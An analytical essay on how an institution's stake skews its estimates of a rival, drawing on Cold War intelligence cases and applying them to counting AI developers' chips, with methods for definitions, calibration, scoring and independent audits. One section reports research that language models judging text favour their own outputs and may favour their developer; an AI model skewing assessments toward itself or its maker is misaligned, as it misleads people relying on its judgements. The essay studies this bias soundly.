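The Air Force had forecast four times as many missiles for mid-1961 as the Army and Navy, but even the Army and Navy's figure was about 12 times the number at Plesetsk. All the estimators therefore shared most of the error. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so analysts relied heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. They did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBM, which was huge and slow to prepare for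 launch, and to wait for better ones.

The CIA's forecast is especially hard to explain by the estimator's interests. The CIA had no missile budget to defend, yet its figure was three times that of the Army and Navy. The Navy's interest is also clearer in hindsight than it would have been beforehand. The Navy could have argued that American missiles should go on submarines because a large Soviet force would be able to destroy them on land. If it had given the highest forecast, people could have attributed that to its budget too.

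The Air Force's dissent of September 1961 is better evidence of bias than its original forecast, because by then it had seen the same photographs as the other agencies and its figure was still at least twice theirs. But the photographs did not cover every possible site, and an officer whose job was to find targets might honestly have worried more about missing some.

### Team B

In 1976 a group of outside experts challenged the CIA's view of the Soviet Union. The president's advisory board on foreign intelligence had proposed such an exercise the year before, and George H. W. Bush, the CIA's new director, agreed to it. Three panels, known together as Team B, received the same secret intelligence as the government analysts writing that year's estimate. One panel studied Soviet air defences, another studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives.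 Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the third panel, which became by far the best known.

The organisers deliberately chose members for Pipes's panel who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. This was a reasonable way to test the strength of the pessimistic case, but it could not show which view was more likely to be right, because there was no third team of experts who thought the agencies were exaggerating. The members' stake was mostly in policy and reputation. Several opposed the arms-control agreements of the time, and some, including Pipes and Paul Nitze, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that campaigned for higher military spending.

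Pipes's panel argued that the CIA paid too much attention to counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. The panel believed the Soviet Union sought superiority and wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. It also predicted that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The Backfire mattered because the two governments disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. In 1984 the Soviet Union had about 235 of them.

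Some of the panel's reasoning made it hard for any evidence to count against its conclusions. The panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had a system for detecting American submarines by means other than sound, yet it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one unnoticed. A lack of evidence can be consistent with successful hiding, but it isn't a reason to believe that something is there.

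A 1989 CIA review found that all the joint estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. This suggests that the agencies' own forecasts were already too high, and that Team B was pushing them further from the truth on this question.

Pipes, who defended the exercise in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), and its other defenders had a serious argument. In the 1960s, after the missile gap turned out to be false, the agencies repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build, and outside critics had good reason to think the agencies were underestimating again. Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight and survive a nuclear war. Counting weapons also may not show what their owner plans to do with them.

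These are good reasons to study intentions, and a wrong bomber forecast does not refute the panel's view of Soviet doctrine. But doctrine is a weak guide to numbers, because a general who plans to win a nuclear war may still lack the factories or money to build 500 bombers.

### How a stake gets into a number

An estimator can produce a biased figure without inventing anything. Suppose a rival has received 80,000 chips and installed 60,000 of them. It also rents chips, 10,000 according to one report and 18,000 according to another, and 5,000 of these are already in the installed count. A neutral analyst might count the installed chips, average the two reports and subtract the overlap, which gives 69,000. An analyst who wants a high number could count deliveries, use the higher report and miss the overlap. That gives 98,000, which the analyst could round to 100,000, a figure 45% higher than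 the neutral one.

Changing the definition from installed chips to delivered chips adds 20,000, the largest step in the example. This step is also the easiest to defend, because both counts are correct. The American command in Vietnam kept its count of enemy forces down mainly the same way, by leaving out the militia.

**Sources.** Choosing the higher report adds another 4,000. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a similar choice in pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to compare local salaries with those in districts that supported its own position. An estimator who uses only published figures can still skew the estimate by choosing among them.

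An analyst who gets a welcome result sees no reason to look for mistakes, and so stops checking early. Suppose that a method is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low. An analyst who wants a high figure accepts a high result but, after a low one, repeats the work and keeps the second answer. The final figure is then too high three times out of four, and the average error is +10%, although each calculation was unbiased. The analyst may believe that the extra checking made the figure more reliable.

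Rounding 98,000 to 100,000 changes the figure little, but readers remember round numbers. An estimator can also describe 98,000 as "nearly 100,000" or "more than 95,000", which leave different impressions. The choice matters more when the estimator has only a range. With a range of 60,000 to 110,000, both "up to 110,000" and "at least 60,000" are true.

An estimator can calculate a figure honestly but publish it only if it helps their case. If five companies each estimate how many chips a rival has and only those with high results publish, the average of the published estimates will be too high even if no company made a biased estimate. Estimators can also have innocent reasons for not publishing. President Eisenhower had U-2 photographs that gave him reason to doubt the missile gap, but he could not use them in public without revealing the flights.

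The accident experiments mostly tested how people read a fixed set of evidence. The students could not choose the case file, change what they were predicting or refuse to answer, whereas a company or agency often can. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much a stake affects published figures.

### Why the direction is hard to predict

An institution can gain from overstating or understating a rival. A high estimate helps to justify more money, fewer regulations or faster work, while a low one can support a claim that a policy is succeeding or reassure investors that a company is ahead. Knowing that an institution has a stake is therefore not enough to tell whether its figure is too high or too low.

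An institution can have reasons to favor both a high estimate and a low one. In 1967 the American command in Vietnam was asking for many more troops, and a high count of enemy forces would have helped justify the request. But the command was also trying to show that it was winning, and its low count served that aim. Daniel Graham, who had defended the low count in Saigon, later served on Pipes's panel and argued that the Soviet threat was greater than the CIA thought.

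An estimator with reasons to make a rival look both weak and strong can do both by using different measures. An export-control agency might report that a rival makes few chips but is catching up quickly, which would suggest both that the controls are working and that the agency needs more staff. An AI developer might tell investors that a competitor has little computing power and tell the government that the same competitor's models are only months behind. All these statements could be true, but readers who hear only one will get a very different picture of the rival depending on which one it is.

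People inside an institution can also have different interests from the institution. An analyst who warns of a threat that never appears may lose less than one who misses a real threat, because a surprise attack is more likely to end careers than an unnecessary bomber programme is. This would push estimates up even in an agency whose leaders wanted a low number. After a famous overestimate, analysts may lower their estimates for fear of repeating it, which could be one reason for the low ICBM forecasts of the 1960s.

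### From interest to error

A stake is a reason to examine an estimate, but it is weak evidence that the estimate is wrong. The people with the largest stake often have the best information. Suppose a chip maker's estimates of its competitor's sales average 10% too high, with a random error of 5%. An independent researcher's estimates are unbiased but have a random error of 30% because the researcher has much less information. The chip maker's typical error, combining bias and random error, is about 11%, so a reader who trusted only the researcher would usually be further from the truth.

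An estimator with no stake may depend on the same data as the interested parties. In 1960 the CIA worked from much the same photographs and production estimates as the Air Force.

A biased estimate can be close to the truth by luck, or because two errors cancel. Nvidia stood to gain if Huawei looked strong, but its figure for Huawei's 2025 sales was much closer to the later shipment count than the Commerce Department's maximum was. Nvidia may still have been biased, but anyone who had rejected its figure because of its motives and accepted the government's instead would have had a less accurate estimate.

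How much weight an interested party's figure deserves depends on what that party would have published if the facts had been different. Suppose that a rival has either 100,000 or 200,000 chips, with equal probability. A developer that wants government support always reports 200,000 when that is the true number, and reports it half the time when the true number is 100,000. A report of 200,000 then has a 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or two-thirds, chance of being correct, while a report of 100,000 is certain to be correct. The low report is stronger evidence because it goes against the developer's interest, as with the banks' "sell" recommendations. If the developer would report 200,000 in either case, its report would provide no evidence about the rival's chip count.

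This reasoning works only if the reader knows whether the developer benefits from a higher or a lower number. If the developer also wanted to reassure its investors, a report of 100,000 could be just as self-serving.

### Language models as estimators

People increasingly ask language models to compare AI developers, including the companies that made those models. Although a model has no salary or shares to protect, its developer chooses how to train it, and the training data may include a lot of the developer's publicity.

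Most of the evidence concerns the narrower question of whether models give higher marks to their own writing. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' judgements with people's. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than the human judges did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the models also favoured some of their competitors. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias was real.

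In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had models judge summaries of news articles. They trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it preferred its own. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference. Another explanation is familiarity, because a model may give higher marks to any text that resembles what it would have written. Familiarity would distort a comparison between developers even if the model had no loyalty to the company that made it.

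These experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Judging a summary is also very different from estimating a rival's chips, so a model's preference for its own writing does not imply a bias about compute. There is little direct evidence on whether models exaggerate their own developer's compute, staff or technical lead. Training a model to be modest about its developer could even lead it to underestimate them.

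Researchers could test this much as Loewenstein and Babcock tested their students. They could give a model a file of evidence about two developers, ask it to estimate each one's compute, and repeat the test with the names swapped. If the model's estimate for the same evidence rises whenever its own maker's name is attached, the name caused the difference. Removing the names would show whether the model had been raising its maker's figure or lowering the rival's. A fixed file would miss any bias in how the model searches for evidence, so the researchers would also need to let it choose its own sources.

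## What makes an estimate of a rival more trustworthy?

Suppose one source says a rival has 100,000 chips and another says 400,000. The second source counted dies, and each chip contains two, so its figure amounts to 200,000 chips. The supplier has not yet delivered a quarter of those, which leaves 150,000. The two sources now differ by a factor of 1.5 instead of 4.

Definitions caused most of the original gap. The two corrections and the remaining dispute multiply together (2 × 4/3 × 3/2 = 4), so logarithms give each factor its share:

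(ln 2 + ln 4/3) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.71

On a logarithmic scale, definitions therefore explain about 71% of the gap, and the other 29% is a disagreement about facts. Measured in chips, definitions would explain 250,000 of the 300,000, or 83%, but the size of each correction would depend on the order in which the analyst makes them. Converting the dies removes 200,000 from the count if done first and 150,000 if done second. The order makes no difference on the logarithmic scale.

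The conversion can also depend on disputed facts. If the undelivered share could be from 10% to 40%, the second source's figure becomes 120,000 to 180,000, and the remaining factor is between 1.2 and 1.8. A split can also reveal a disagreement when the headline figures match. Two sources that both report 200,000 differ by a factor of two if only one of them counted dies and each chip has two dies.

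### Choosing the definition first

An estimator who writes down the unit, boundary and date before counting can't later pick the definition that gives the most convenient total. In Vietnam, General Abrams recommended leaving the militia out of the count after working out how much they would add to it. CAISI, by contrast, chose its benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek's results. Publishing the definition in advance is better still, because outsiders can then check whether the estimator kept to it.

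This doesn't help much if the estimator can already guess which definition will suit them. Definitions also sometimes have to change, for instance when a manufacturer starts selling a new kind of chip. The estimator can then publish one period under both the old and new definitions, so that readers don't mistake the new definition's effect for growth.

Where several definitions are reasonable, the estimator can give a total for each. The second source in the example could have published 400,000 dies, 200,000 chips ordered and 150,000 delivered. People will still quote whichever number suits them, but if the totals are all in the same table, anyone can look up the others. In the 1967 Vietnam estimate, the militia appeared only in the text, where readers could easily miss them.

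Estimators should also count their own side the same way they count the rival. If two identical companies each have 3 gigawatts under contract and 1 gigawatt running, either can make the other look three times as large by comparing the other's contracted capacity with its own running capacity.

A developer could also test its method on itself by giving a team only public information about the company and asking them to estimate its chip count as they would a rival's. If the team estimates 60,000 chips when the company has 80,000, the method has missed a quarter of them. The developer would then have one measured error, though the same correction might not apply to a rival, which may hide more or less than the developer does.

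### Finding the assumption that matters most

An analyst can vary one assumption at a time and see how much the estimate changes. Suppose a site has 200 megawatts of IT power, three-quarters of its racks are full, and each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server. The best estimate is then 100,000 chips.

| Assumption | Plausible range | Resulting number of chips |
|---|---|---|
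| IT power | 180–220 MW | 90,000–110,000 |
| Share of racks filled | 50–100% | 67,000–133,000 |
| Power per chip | 1.4–1.6 kW | 94,000–107,000 |

This estimate depends most on the share of racks filled, so a supplier's delivery records would improve it more than a sharper satellite image of the cooling equipment.

The test's reliability depends on the ranges chosen. An estimator who is too sure of an assumption will give it a narrow range and conclude that it hardly matters. Changing one assumption at a time also understates the total uncertainty. If all three assumptions were wrong in the same direction, the site could have as few as 56,000 chips or as many as 157,000.

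### Probability words and recorded dissent

American intelligence analysts work under ICD 203, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015). They must state any assumption on which their argument depends and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They must also describe the weaknesses of their sources, including possible bias, and consider other explanations. They may not shape a judgement to support a policy.

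ICD 203 also gives probability words numerical meanings, because people interpret the same word differently. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report had meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
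| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

These terms work for a count only if the analyst attaches them to a definite claim. "The rival likely has more than 150,000 delivered chips" means there is a 55% to 80% chance that the count is above 150,000. "The rival likely has about 150,000 chips" is much harder to check, because "about" has no stated range.

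Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good their evidence and reasoning are. Two analysts might both think there is a 70% chance that a rival has more than 150,000 chips, one after studying customs records and the other after hearing from a single informant. The second should have less confidence and be more willing to change the estimate. For example, NIU, the American intelligence agencies' university, says it makes no sense to predict with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow.

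A practitioner who has worked on thousands of assessments writes in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of them used the scale, and calls it restrictive and cumbersome. The same writer takes "quite unlikely" to mean less than 30%, which matches none of the directive's seven ranges.

ODNI requires agencies to tell readers about significant disagreements between them. The 1960 missile estimate did this by printing separate forecasts from the Air Force, the CIA, and the Army and Navy. Under the same rule, the Vietnam estimate should have shown the CIA's higher total beside MACV's. A dissent is most useful if it includes a number and identifies the disputed assumption, because readers can then use later evidence to judge who was closer.

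An analyst under pressure to change a figure can complain to an ombudsman at ODNI. Analysts at other agencies normally have to complain inside their own agency first, unless they think that would expose them. Companies and research institutes would have to adopt these rules voluntarily.

### Trials of structured analysis

Intelligence agencies also teach structured techniques, which break an analyst's reasoning into set steps. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), designed by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. The analyst lists possible explanations in columns and evidence in rows, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, however much evidence supports the others.

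Trials have found little benefit from analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects in six invented cases were gang members or street artists. Those who used ACH did no better than those who used no technique on several tests of whether their probabilities were logically consistent.

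Professional analysts did no better with analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in an earlier trial that Karvetski and Mandel review. Fifty British analysts estimated the probability that a man belonged to each of four tribes. Their four answers should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it. That difference could be due to chance. ACH helped analysts recognise which clues were useful, but it didn't make their final probabilities more accurate. But adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 brought the reduction to 61%.

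ACH may also encourage double counting. In another experiment, people using it treated two perfectly correlated clues as independent evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Chip estimates often share sources, so double counting would be a serious fault there.

Some evidence favours structured techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using such techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. But analysts had chosen when to use them, so the reports' topics or the analysts themselves may explain the difference. Countries also teach the techniques differently (*Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations*, 2025), so a result from one training course may not apply to another.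 None of these trials tested estimates of a quantity, such as a number of chips.

### Arguing against one's own figure

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case has better experimental support. In the accident experiment by Babcock and colleagues, it cut the gap between the two sides' predictions by more than three-quarters. It also reduced the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%, and average legal costs from $27,308 to $13,478. Individual pairs who did the exercise could still disagree widely, but the plaintiff's prediction was no longer consistently higher, so the exercise reduced their bias but left much of their uncertainty.

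A chip maker that thinks a competitor's output is high could do the same by listing reasons why its estimate might be too high, such as a memory shortage or dies it has counted twice. This takes almost no effort, though Stark and Milyavsky's larger experiment found a less consistent benefit. It can't help when a superior has already decided the answer, as with the Vietnam count, which some officers kept low even though they knew what was wrong with it.

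### Independent teams and published methods

Several estimates are worth less than their number suggests if they share sources or assumptions. When n equally good estimates have errors with correlation ρ between each pair, averaging them reduces random error only as much as this number of fully independent estimates would:

Equivalent independent estimates = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. The correlation is usually a guess, so it helps to ask where each team got its data.

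Agreement between teams' estimates is good evidence when the teams use the same definition, different data, and methods that could easily have given different answers. ChinaTalk's supply and demand totals match, but the methods behind them could not easily have given different answers. The teams should also finish before seeing each other's results. Choosing team members for their views weakens the exercise, as with Team B, whose organisers wanted pessimists.

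Disagreement between independent teams can be just as informative. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) describes analysts who had the same evidence and no career stake in the result. Their estimates of one effect ranged from an odds ratio of 0.89, meaning slightly lower odds of the outcome, to 2.93, meaning nearly triple the odds. The differences came from how each analyst had set up the problem, not from expertise or prior beliefs. If only one team had done the analysis, readers would not have known how much its answer depended on the setup.

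Publishing the model behind an estimate lets outsiders look for such choices and for mistakes. A correction log shows how much each mistake changed the estimate, as with the double-counted Oracle chips in Epoch AI's ownership data. A long log is not in itself a sign of poor work, because an estimator with no corrections may have checked less. Logs should also separate new facts from new methods, so that readers don't think a developer has doubled its chips when only the method has changed.

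Openness can harm the estimator. Market analysts earn money by selling their models, and intelligence agencies could expose an informant. A rival can also learn which evidence to hide. If the Allies had published their tank estimates during the war, German factories would probably have started giving their tanks random serial numbers.

### Scoring past estimates

Few people know how accurate their own estimates are. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When the officials thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). They were especially prone to believing false statements, a bias that would be harmful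 when judging whether a rival has a secret data centre.

Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance, but training does not dependably help. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared 214 new forecasters who had received probability training with 199 who had not. The trained forecasters used the techniques in their written explanations, but their forecasts were not reliably more accurate.

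Some intelligence analysts do much better than Friedman's officials. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts by a Canadian unit over about six years. When the unit gave events a 75% chance, about 75% of them happened, and its small errors came mostly from too little confidence, as Policy Options explains. The analysts may have had an advantage because they were writing about subjects they followed for a living, while the officials were answering a survey. But according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy, so they can't tell whether they forecast more like the Canadian analysts or Friedman's officials.

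Chip estimates are easy to score once the truth is known. About nine out of ten 90% intervals should contain the true value. If only 12 of an estimator's 20 intervals do, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, provided that the estimates are independent. An estimator could pass this test by making every interval enormous, so a better score also penalises width:

Score = width of the interval + 20 × distance by which the truth falls outside it

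Lower scores are better, and the multiplier of 20 is the standard one for a 90% interval. Suppose one estimator gives 100,000 to 200,000 chips and another gives 50,000 to 400,000. If the true count is 150,000, they score 100,000 and 350,000, so the narrower interval scores better. If the true count is 230,000, the first estimator's score rises to 700,000 while the second's stays at 350,000, so the wider interval scores better.

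A rival's full figures may never become public, but companies sometimes disclose some of them, which lets us check earlier estimates. SpaceX's stock-market filing gave the number of chips at Colossus 2, and Anthropic's gave its headcount on a stated date. We can now compare these figures with any dated estimates published before the filings. Accuracy about companies that file accounts is only partial evidence of accuracy about secretive ones.

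### Better access to the facts

Audited accounts show what a company spent and what it owes. Anthropic's October 2026 filing let outsiders check OpenAI's claims about Anthropic's revenue, though half-year figures in such filings don't have to be fully audited. A company that files gives up a lot of secrecy, because competitors learn about its prices, suppliers and contracts. Anthropic accepted this to list its shares, but a company that stays private seldom has to reveal as much. Accounts are also in dollars, so estimators still have to work out how many chips the money bought.

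The largest gap in estimates of China's compute is the number of chips it rents abroad, and reports from cloud companies about their customers would fill it. Under the American rule of November 2026, some foreign data centres must give this information to the government, which could publish a total without naming customers. Even a total can reveal roughly how much one customer rents if that customer accounts for most of it, and a customer that rents through a shell company could be missing from the reports.

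Outside evaluators working inside AI developers could see things that never appear in accounts, such as unreleased models and how much compute goes to research. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, which includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The auditor or evaluator would assess safety practices, so any facts about chips or staff would be a by-product.

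Anthropic has since given six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports but can ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed. The architecture exception matters because estimates of training compute depend on a model's number of active parameters, which is an architectural detail.

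OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups on 16 November. The groups can use some internal resources, such as source code and training data, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information. One of the groups, Apollo Research, says it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

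The companies have a lot of control over the people checking them, though they also have reason to worry about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and already runs a joint business group with.

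One proposal would protect trade secrets by barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. It would also make comparisons harder, because the best person to compare two companies is someone who has counted both in the same way. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle compare them if both companies let it publish the results.

Inspectors could count chips on site. Nvidia did this at Megaspeed's sites, but as a supplier checking its own customer. Inspecting a rival country's data centres would require its government's consent, and the White House accord covers only promises by American companies. Inspections could also reveal customers, security arrangements and how a developer connects its chips.

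Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a company declares 100,000 chips and a share f of them is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one gap is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the declared chips were missing, 60 checks would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. The company must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, and the inspectors need a way to recognise a chip moved from another site. This method tests only whether the declared chips are there, so it would not find another 50,000 chips in a building the company had left off its list.
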